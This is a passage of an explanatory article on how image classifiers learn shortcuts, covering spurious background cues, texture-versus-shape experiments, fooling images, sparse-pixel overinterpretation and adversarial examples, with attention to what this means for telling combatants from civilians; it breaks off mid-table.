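# Image classifiers that rely on the wrong features, and what that means for telling combatants from civilians

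## How an image classifier learns, and how it can be right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a set of categories. Biologists use classifiers to sort wildlife camera photographs by species, pathologists use them to look for tumours in tissue slides, and armed forces use closely related programs to find vehicles and people in drone video. The program works out its own rules from example pictures that people have labelled, and its developers then measure how often it labels new pictures correctly. A high score is good evidence that the rules work on pictures of that kind, but it doesn't show what the rules are. Researchers have repeatedly found classifiers that got the right answer by relying on something other than the object, such as the grass under a cow or a metal marker that one hospital places on its X-rays.

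### From a picture to an answer

A computer stores a digital picture as a grid of numbers. Each point of the grid (a pixel) normally has three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue, so a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A classifier passes these through many layers of arithmetic and produces one probability per category. The probability it gives its own answer is its confidence, which may differ from how often it is right.

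Training changes the multipliers inside the layers, known as weights. A typical model has tens of millions of them. They start out random, so the first answers are guesses. For each labelled picture the training program computes a loss, which measures the error. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Calculus then yields, for every weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss L, and the program moves the weight a short step that way:

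w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the length of the step. The program repeats this step over all the pictures, usually many times, until the average loss stops falling.

Any pattern in the numbers that helps predict the label will lower that average, which has no term for cows or any other object. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invisible Shortcuts* that a model uses a predictive cue whether or not the cue fits the intended task, because training only minimises error.

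### Types of model

For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network. It slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds wherever a particular pattern occurs, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

The vision transformer drops most of these assumptions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers and let the model relate every patch to every other. The model has to learn from data how the patches are arranged. When trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After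 training on 14 million to 300 million pictures, it matched or beat them.

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one called CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. At each training step, the model scores every pairing of a picture with a text in a batch. Training raises the scores of the matching pairs and lowers the rest. To classify a picture, a user supplies the category names as text and takes the one that CLIP scores as the best match. CLIP equalled the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures that ResNet-50 was trained on. Other vision-language models answer questions about a picture in sentences.

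A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, while an object detector marks where objects are, usually with boxes, and names each one. It may return no boxes or several dozen. It can miss an object, misname it, or produce a false positive, which means reporting an object that isn't there. Many detectors are built around a convolutional network or a transformer, so the same question arises about what they rely on as with classifiers.

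### Features and shortcuts

A feature is any measurable pattern in a picture that a model uses to reach its answer. It can be as large as a skyline or as small as a faint regularity in the noise. A spurious feature appears alongside the right answer in the training pictures but does not make that answer right. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, a network can keep its training error low by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

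A decision rule of that kind is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of real use. The paper narrows down the set of all possible rules to those that fit the training pictures, then to those that also work on new pictures of the same kind, and finally to those that keep working when the pictures change in a systematic way. The rule that the developers intended should be in the last group, while shortcuts get only as far as the second.

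Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new drawings with the same layout very well. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy dropped to that of guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training set, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures indicates which rule is the intended one. The choice of model also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from relying on position.

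Researchers call this phenomenon "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" or the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals). In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that researchers who use these different names mostly cite work from their own circle, although they study the same problem.

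### Why a test on pictures from the same source is not enough

A model can simply memorise its training pictures, so developers shuffle the collection, set part of it aside before training, and test the finished model on that part. This test catches memorisation but not shortcuts, because random shuffling spreads the collection's patterns evenly over both parts. If cows stand on grass in the training pictures, they stand on grass in the test pictures too. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and that it destroys information about how the data differ from one source to the next, which would separate stable patterns from accidental ones.

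These regularities can be hard for a person to notice. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports an experiment in which networks had to identify which of three large, varied internet collections a picture came from. Their accuracy on held-out pictures was 84.7%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

A held-out score can mislead a developer into choosing a rule that relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a training collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the background agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. The animal's shape is sometimes hard to read, so a rule based on shape is right 90% of the time. The background rule makes half as many errors, so a developer who compares the two rules on held-out pictures from the same collection will keep the background rule.

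If a model weighs both cues in the statistically best way, and the cues err independently, its confidence when they agree should be (0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), or 99.4%. When they conflict, the background is more likely to be right, by 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or roughly 68% to 32%. The model therefore follows the background in every conflict, so it gives the same answers as the background rule, and shape affects only its confidence.

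| Test pictures | Background rule correct | Shape rule correct | Average confidence of the model that weighs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Background carries no information | 50% | 90% | 84% |
| Pairing reversed (cows on sand, camels on grass, 95% of the time) | 5% | 90% | 72% |

The other two rows differ from the top row by a distribution shift, a difference between the pictures a model is trained on and those it is used on. On the same-source test the model looks excellent, and even its confidence matches its accuracy. When the pairing is reversed, it is wrong 19 times out of 20, but its confidence still averages 72%.

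Arjovsky and colleagues built a version of this situation by training networks to separate low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given the same digits in grey scored 73.5% on the training sets, which made it worse by the usual measure, but 73.0% on the test set.

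Real networks seldom rely on a single cue. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds onto land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network's average accuracy was 97.3% on a test weighted to the same proportions, but its accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A rule based only on the background would have got every picture in that group wrong, so the network had learned something about the birds, but not enough to classify them reliably when the background was misleading.

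### What happens with a new source

Hospital X-rays provide a naturally occurring example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of the scans showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. They measured performance as the probability that a network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on held-out scans from the same two institutions and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. A rule that ranked the held-out scans only by the institution they came from scored 0.861. A network could certainly have learned such a rule, since another network trained to identify a scan's source was right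 more than 99.9% of the time at each institution.

To check this explanation, the researchers drew new training sets in which only the rates of pneumonia differed. When the rates were equal at both institutions, the network did about as well on Indiana scans as on held-out scans from the institutions it was trained on. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score rose on the held-out scans but not on the Indiana scans. Predicted probabilities were also unreliable at a new institution. When a network trained at Mount Sinai was applied to NIH scans, a rise of ten percentage points in predicted probability corresponded to a rise of about half a point in the actual rate of pneumonia. The evidence is limited because Indiana supplied only 39 scans with pneumonia, which makes the scores there imprecise. Within that margin of error, networks trained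 at a single institution also did no worse in Indiana than on their own held-out scans.

A lower score on a new source does not by itself prove that a model used a shortcut, because the new pictures may just be harder. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in a task that involved detecting heads of wheat in photographs of fields. A detector trained on European fields scored 49.6% on test fields that were mostly outside Europe. One that had also trained on some pictures from the test regions scored 63.3% on the same test pictures, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. Koh and colleagues chose their ten collections because accuracy fell in them. They also found real shifts that did little harm, including a change of location in pictures for self-driving cars, so the effect of a given shift needs to be measured case by case.

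In the 95/90 example, the shortcut was the better rule for the training pictures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a further problem that arises when several rules do equally well. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights. The models had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved differently once conditions changed. On this account, a held-out test supports only a claim about average performance on future data from the same source. For broader claims, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests: scoring subgroups separately, testing on data that differ in a known way, or altering one aspect of a picture to see whether the answer changes. These tests are far more informative, but they cover only the differences that somebody thought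 to include.

Researchers can also examine a trained model directly. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) mapped the image regions tied to known shortcuts in five collections and found recurring patterns in both convolutional networks and vision transformers (*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*). *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents an automatic search for spurious features inside a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with examples for the categories "freight car" and "hummingbird".

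The features that real image classifiers use matter for weapons because the law of war allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A classifier trained to tell combatants from civilians would learn from examples, as other image classifiers do, and it might make the same errors.

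## The cat with elephant skin: texture against shape

Some results suggested that convolutional networks rely on texture, a fine pattern repeated across a surface, such as fur or gravel. The common account had been that they recognise objects by shape, building up from edges to wheels and windows to a whole car. But networks could classify pictures with thoroughly scrambled shapes, and they did badly on line sketches, which keep an object's shape and drop its surface. One network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects, still had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers 70% of the time.

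Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the two explanations against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best-known one shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. They presented the work at a major machine-learning conference in 2019, and their pictures became the standard test of whether a classifier relies on shape or texture.

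### The cue-conflict experiment

The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and aeroplane. They also collected 48 pictures of textures. For an animal, the texture picture was typically a close-up of skin or fur. A single bottle has no such surface, so the texture picture for that category showed many bottles crowded together. The researchers planned to test four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and they kept only pictures that all four classified correctly.

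They then merged the two sets by style transfer, which uses a trained network to repaint one picture in the manner of another. The program records which of the network's filters respond at each place in the object photograph, which preserves the layout. It also records how strongly pairs of filters respond together over the whole texture picture, which preserves the surface pattern but not where anything is. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it matches both records. Combining a photograph of a cat with a patch of elephant skin produces a cat's outline covered in wrinkled hide.

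ResNet-50, one of the four networks, classified the original photograph as a tabby cat with 71% probability. It classified the merged picture as an Indian elephant with 64% probability, and the next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

Ten people classified the same 1,280 merged pictures. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise to limit further processing. Participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral between shape and texture and included the sentence "There is no right or wrong answer". The analysis left out the 80 pictures in which shape and texture came from the same category.

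Geirhos and colleagues write that a cat with elephant texture "is an elephant to CNNs, and still a cat to humans". When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Further tests supported this reading. Another ten people, told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, still showed a substantial preference for shape. Deeper networks, more compact networks and a network trained on a different photograph collection all behaved like the original four. One control gave less clear support, because the networks' preference for texture was weaker when the researchers cut textures to fit an object's silhouette and left the background white.

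A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images repainted in the styles of random paintings classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, so the network's design does not force it to rely on texture.

### What the score leaves out

The percentages above are values of a measure called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 100 merged pictures. It names the shape's category 20 times, the texture's category 60 times and neither 20 times. Its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 60), or 0.25. The 20 "neither" answers have vanished from the result. Very different networks can therefore get the same score, as these invented examples show:

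| Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 15 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |

A network that moved from the top row to the third would double its shape bias by getting worse at textures, without recognising any more shapes.

Answers that match neither shape nor texture are common. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with all the categories they were trained on. On average, the networks gave the shape's category for 4% of the merged pictures and the texture's for 21%, so three-quarters of their answers would not have counted. Restricting the answers to the categories in the test raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape figure by the sum of the two gives a shape bias of 0.16 with all categories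 and 0.40 with the restricted set, for the same networks and pictures.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures given to a large vision-language model with a shape bias of 0.60, without retraining it. The more they blurred the pictures, the higher its shape bias rose, because blurring removes fine texture and leaves outlines. The same effect can account for the shape bias of 0.99 that earlier researchers measured for Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures. Imagen first shrinks the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel worked on both this study and the original experiment.

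These findings do not eliminate the original gap between people and networks. But a higher shape bias can come from better use of shape, worse use of texture, or blurrier pictures, and the number alone does not distinguish between these causes.

### Removing one cue at a time

A more direct challenge came from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They found three flaws in the design of the experiment:

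- The texture pictures carried more than texture. A picture repainted with "chair texture" can contain recognisable pieces of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to local shape, the form of small parts such as an ear or a wheel.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, background included, while the shape filled only part of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

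In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background of the merged pictures and retested 86 models. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as it does when researchers retrain networks on repainted pictures.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 ordinary photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and measured how much of the original accuracy was left. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. Fur and gravel fade into flat patches, while sharp edges stay. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares, which leaves many ears and wheels whole but in the wrong places. A 6-by-6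 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also cuts through these small parts and so disrupts local shape. A fourth version removed colour.

Twenty people took the same test. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from an alphabetical list of category names without icons. They could also press a "not clear" button. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained.

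| | Texture suppressed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| Vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP (vision-language) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Shuffling squares leaves the texture inside them untouched, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 grid. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28%, against 76% for people, so it evidently needed the small parts to be intact. The same design kept 62% after a modern training recipe, with longer training and more heavily altered pictures, but EfficientNet, which also had modern training, kept only 24%. CLIP kept 76%, the same as people.

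The basic ResNet-50 still depended on texture, and more than people did. When texture was suppressed, the network lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. When Burgert and colleagues ran the test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, many of which are closely related, such as breeds of dog, suppressing texture left an average of 62% of accuracy per category. Disrupting local shape did more damage, leaving 24%.

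The comparison between the two cues is also uneven. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail they counted as texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure they counted as shape. Some of the larger drop in performance after shuffling may simply be due to shuffling removing more of its cue. Comparing people with networks is safer, because both were tested on the same pictures.

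Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from a shuffled picture over an intact one. With an 8-by-8 grid, the edges alone lowered the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, compared with 7% for actual shuffling. On a grid that fine, the false edges could account for roughly half of the drop, although drawing them also interrupts the object's outlines a little. The scoring rule mattered less. The main test counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Accepting the most likely category regardless of its probability raised the basic ResNet-50's score under the 6-by-6 shuffle from 28% to 36%.

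Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shape, texture and colour overlap, so no filter removes one without affecting the others. They add that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the test, such as by blanking out squares, which may have prepared those networks for it. Their human results come from glimpses of images and a short list of categories, and may not carry over to everyday vision.

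### Pictures taken from above

In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether the balance between cues depends on the kind of picture. They trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite pictures. Networks for everyday photographs lost the most performance when local shape was disrupted. Networks for medical images tended to depend more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in skin and tissue.

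The networks for aerial and satellite pictures depended on texture more than the other two groups did. Suppressing texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five collections. Removing colour also lowered accuracy, while shuffling did less harm than it did with everyday photographs. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the dependence on texture and colour only somewhat.

Burgert and colleagues explain that many of the categories in such collections, such as farmland and residential areas, are patterns that repeat across the ground and have no fixed outline, so a network that uses texture to identify them is doing the task properly. The result shows that findings from everyday photographs may not hold for pictures taken from aircraft or satellites, which armed forces use heavily. It doesn't settle how a detector finds a vehicle or a person in such pictures, because the networks here were all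 classifiers.

### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues asked 22 participants to name the shape's category and the texture's category in merged pictures from the original set. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also agreed with each other more about shape (0.73) than about texture (0.29), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people often cannot tell what a texture is supposed to be, they preferred shape in the 2018 experiment partly because it was easier to recognize.

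The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 source pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. To isolate shape, a program draws an object's contours in white on black. To isolate texture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

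The scoring is also different. A network gets 1 for a picture if the right category is its first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and 1/100 if it is the hundredth. The test averages these scores separately for the shape pictures and the texture pictures, so weakness on one cue no longer looks like strength on the other. Kim and colleagues showed the benefit by storing the weights of several ResNets at lower and lower precision, which degrades the networks. As the networks' accuracy fell, their shape bias on the original pictures went up, but both of their scores on the new test went down.

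On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference between texture and shape. Texture made up 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to use both cues better. This counts against the idea that using texture is a flaw that training should remove.

REFINED-BIAS has its own limits. The researchers chose categories that both networks and people could recognise from the cue being tested, and the results were mixed with less distinctive categories. The shape and texture pictures also show different objects, so a balanced score means that a network can use texture to recognise strawberries and shape to recognise hourglasses, but not that it would follow shape if the two conflicted. Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues, which in their comparison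 did not detect the greater use of shape that they expected from networks trained to rely on it.

### The arrangement of the parts

All of these tests mix two kinds of shape, the form of the small parts and their arrangement. Doshi and colleagues isolated the arrangement with visual anagrams. Each anagram has 16 square pieces that form one animal in one layout and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. They made the anagrams with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, they combined the generator's correction for the wolf in one layout with its correction for the elephant in the other, until the same pieces formed both animals.

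The two pictures contain exactly the same pieces, so a model cannot tell them apart by counting textures or parts. It scores a point only if it names both animals correctly. The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal, so guessing would get a pair right about once in 81 tries. Models can gain little from telltale patterns along the seams between pieces, because networks that can use only small patches, up to 33 pixels across, scored between 1% and 6%.

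ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the pairs. A vision transformer trained on labelled pictures solved 23.6%, while a transformer of the same size from SigLIP, a vision-language model trained much like CLIP, solved 77.8%. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%, so their ImageNet accuracy did not reveal this difference. The best of the 86 models came close to the human score.

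Training on repainted pictures, which had raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, made little or no difference to the anagram score. Those networks had learned to rely less on texture without learning much about how parts fit together. The anagram score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with how far a model relies on the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32). The anagrams are synthetic paintings of a few animals, though, so the exact scores may not hold for photographs of other things.

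### What training with text changes

The models that came closest to people in these tests were often trained on text as well as pictures. The text may explain the result, since a caption describes what an object is and not what its surface looks like, but CLIP also differs from a basic ResNet-50 in several other ways, including its design and its far larger training set. According to *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025), CLIP relies on texture early in training and moves towards shape later.

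Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, came closer to isolating the effect. They trained ordinary classifiers on the same labelled pictures with and without help from a language model. In one version, an extra term in the loss pushed the classifier to represent two categories as similar when their written descriptions were similar. The classifiers trained with this help shifted from texture towards shape on merged pictures, though that test is open to the objections above. They also kept more of their accuracy as the researchers repainted ordinary test pictures more heavily, a result that does not depend on the shape-bias ratio.

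Models can also learn to use shape better without text. DINOv2, a transformer that learned from pictures with no labels or captions, solved 61% of the anagrams in one version. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports near-human shape bias from a training schedule modelled on how human vision develops.

Adding a language model after the picture-processing part has been trained does not reliably make a system use shape more. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested models that answer questions about pictures in words. Most had a shape bias between 0.53 and 0.74, compared with about 0.60 for CLIP, which many of them contain. The researchers compared 11 of the full systems with their own picture-processing parts. Only four differed significantly, and two of those used shape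 less. The wording of the question had a clearer effect. Prompts that asked for shape or for texture moved the score as high as 0.72 or as low as 0.49, with little change in accuracy. The models evidently had access to both cues, and the question influenced which one determined the answer.

### What survives of the claim

Convolutional networks with basic ImageNet training depend more than people do on small-scale patterns, which include both textures and the shapes of small parts, and make little use of how the parts are arranged. The claim that networks recognise objects by texture instead of shape is therefore too strong, even for the networks of 2018. The same design behaves differently after different training, and some recent models come close to people, so each model has to be tested separately.

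None of these experiments tested whether a model could tell one kind of person from another. The distinction between local patterns and their arrangement would matter for that task. Camouflage cloth is a texture and a rifle is a small part of the picture, but raised hands have meaning only in relation to the rest of the body. A model that relies on local patterns might therefore recognize a soldier but miss that the soldier is surrendering.

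## Static, border pixels and camera traces: patterns people do not notice

Image classifiers respond to textures and small parts of objects, which people can also see but give less weight. They also respond to patterns that people ignore, such as the outermost pixels of a photograph, and to patterns that people cannot see, such as the faint marks that a camera and its software leave on every picture. A developer who looks through a training collection may notice that all the cows stand on grass, but is unlikely to notice these ignored or invisible patterns.

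### Static and stripes

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made "fooling images", which look to people like television static or abstract wallpaper. Networks labelled many of these images as familiar things, such as a lion or a starfish, with more than 99% confidence.

A program made the pictures by randomly changing a stock of images and having the network score the results. If the network gave a picture a higher probability for some category than it had given any earlier picture, the program kept that picture and went on changing it. In one version, the program changed each pixel separately, which produced static. In the other, it changed a formula that calculates colour from position, which produced stripes, grids and symmetrical shapes.

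The researchers tested two convolutional networks. LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, gave both static and patterns of stripes and grids a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 rounds. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 22%, although 45 categories had a picture that scored at least 99%. The median for stripes and grids reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

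The way a classifier calculates confidence helps to explain these figures. For each category i the network computes a raw score z_i, and then turns the n scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The probabilities must add up to 1, and neither network had a category for "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If one of 1,000 scores is 16.1 higher than each of the others, its category gets a probability of 99.99%, even if all the scores are low. A picture can therefore get a near-certain "starfish" label without looking like a starfish, if it has more of whatever separates starfish from the other categories.

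The patterned pictures did contain such features. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated a single element, and the network's confidence often fell slightly when the researchers deleted some of the copies. A network that took account of how parts fit together should have become less confident with every extra copy, since real objects rarely have dozens of the same part. This is consistent with ResNet-50's low score on the visual anagrams.

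Some fooling images also fooled a second network with different starting weights or a different design, while others fooled only the network used to make them. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the digit network's training set as an extra category. The retrained network recognised those images, but the program could still find new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

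Both networks are small and old by the standards of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that more training data or more categories might make a network harder to fool, because AlexNet was less confident about the pictures evolved for dogs and cats, which have many categories in ImageNet. Their experiment doesn't show whether a current transformer or vision-language model would label such pictures confidently.

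### A small share of the pixels

Fooling images are artificial, so a network might never be given one in ordinary use. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used real photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Their program repeatedly blanked out the pixels that mattered least to the network's confidence and left the rest unchanged, until it had a small set that was still enough for a confident answer. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in pixels that mean nothing to people.

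They first used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as ship and bird. From each picture they kept the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest, about 51 out of 1,024. A ResNet-18 classified 95.2% of the full test pictures correctly and 94.8% of the reduced ones, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the reduced ones. Two other convolutional networks performed similarly. Four people who tried to classify reduced versions of 100 pictures were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

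This might have been a quirk of that one network, since the search followed the network's own confidence. A second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified just 26% of the first one's remnants correctly. But new networks trained only on remnants scored about 95% on the remnants of test pictures, compared with about 51% for networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are real regularities of the collection, and that it contains many different sets of them. This conclusion calls for some caution because the first network's answer guided the choice of pixels. The positions of the surviving pixels may therefore reveal that answer, and a new network could learn to read it from them.

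The main ImageNet test used Inception v3, another convolutional network. On average, it needed only 9% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels clustered along the borders, although the object is usually near the middle. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

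A network that can classify a picture from certain pixels alone may not rely on them when it has the whole picture. The search method also affects which pixels are found. ImageNet pictures are so large that the researchers needed a faster method. On CIFAR-10, that method also favoured the edges, although the slower one had found other sets of pixels that worked equally well. In one CIFAR-10 network, a cluster along the bottom edge came only from the way the program broke ties. The border of an ImageNet picture therefore often holds enough information for a confident answer, but how much the network normally uses it is less certain.

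Carter and colleagues found that the networks needed fewer pixels for the pictures they got wrong than for those they got right, even though they were less confident about the wrong ones. Lower confidence would normally mean that they needed more pixels.

All the networks in these tests were convolutional, so the results are weak evidence about transformers or vision-language models. One of the networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and it showed the same behaviour.

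### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. The usual definition requires the alteration to be small. If x is the list of numbers that make up the original picture and x′ is the altered list, then the model must give x′ a wrong label, and the two lists must satisfy

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The left side measures the size of the change, for instance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The limit ε is low enough that people see little or no difference. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a typical limit is 0.5. If the change is spread evenly, each number can change by 0.009, or about two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

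Changes made to an image to fool one network often fool others that have a different design and were trained on different images. This is a concern wherever someone has a reason to deceive the model, as an enemy in war does.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from patterns that actually predict the label. Many researchers had regarded them as defects of the networks, caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

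Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary pictures contain many features that are useful but not robust. Their definitions of these terms are simplest for two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each picture x, scaled so that the average is zero. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to every picture.

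An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a cat picture is shifted up or down by 0.01 according to a fixed pattern, and the numbers in a dog picture are shifted the opposite way. The numbers also vary at random by about 0.1, so a person would be unlikely to see the pattern. A program that averages all the numbers, counting each one as positive or negative according to the pattern, gets +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. The random error in this average is 0.1/√3,072, or 0.0018, so the program is practically never wrong. But shifting every number in a cat picture by 0.02 against the pattern, about five steps out of 255, changes the average from +0.01 to −0.01, and the program labels the cat a dog.

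To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They chose a new target category for every training picture, and altered the picture slightly so that the classifier put it in that category. A dog still looked like a dog, but the classifier's answer might now be "cat".
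3. They replaced the correct label with the target category, so this picture of a dog now had the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

They chose the target category either at random or by a fixed rule, which might turn all dogs into cats and all cats into birds. The table shows how many ordinary test pictures the new networks classified correctly.

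| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
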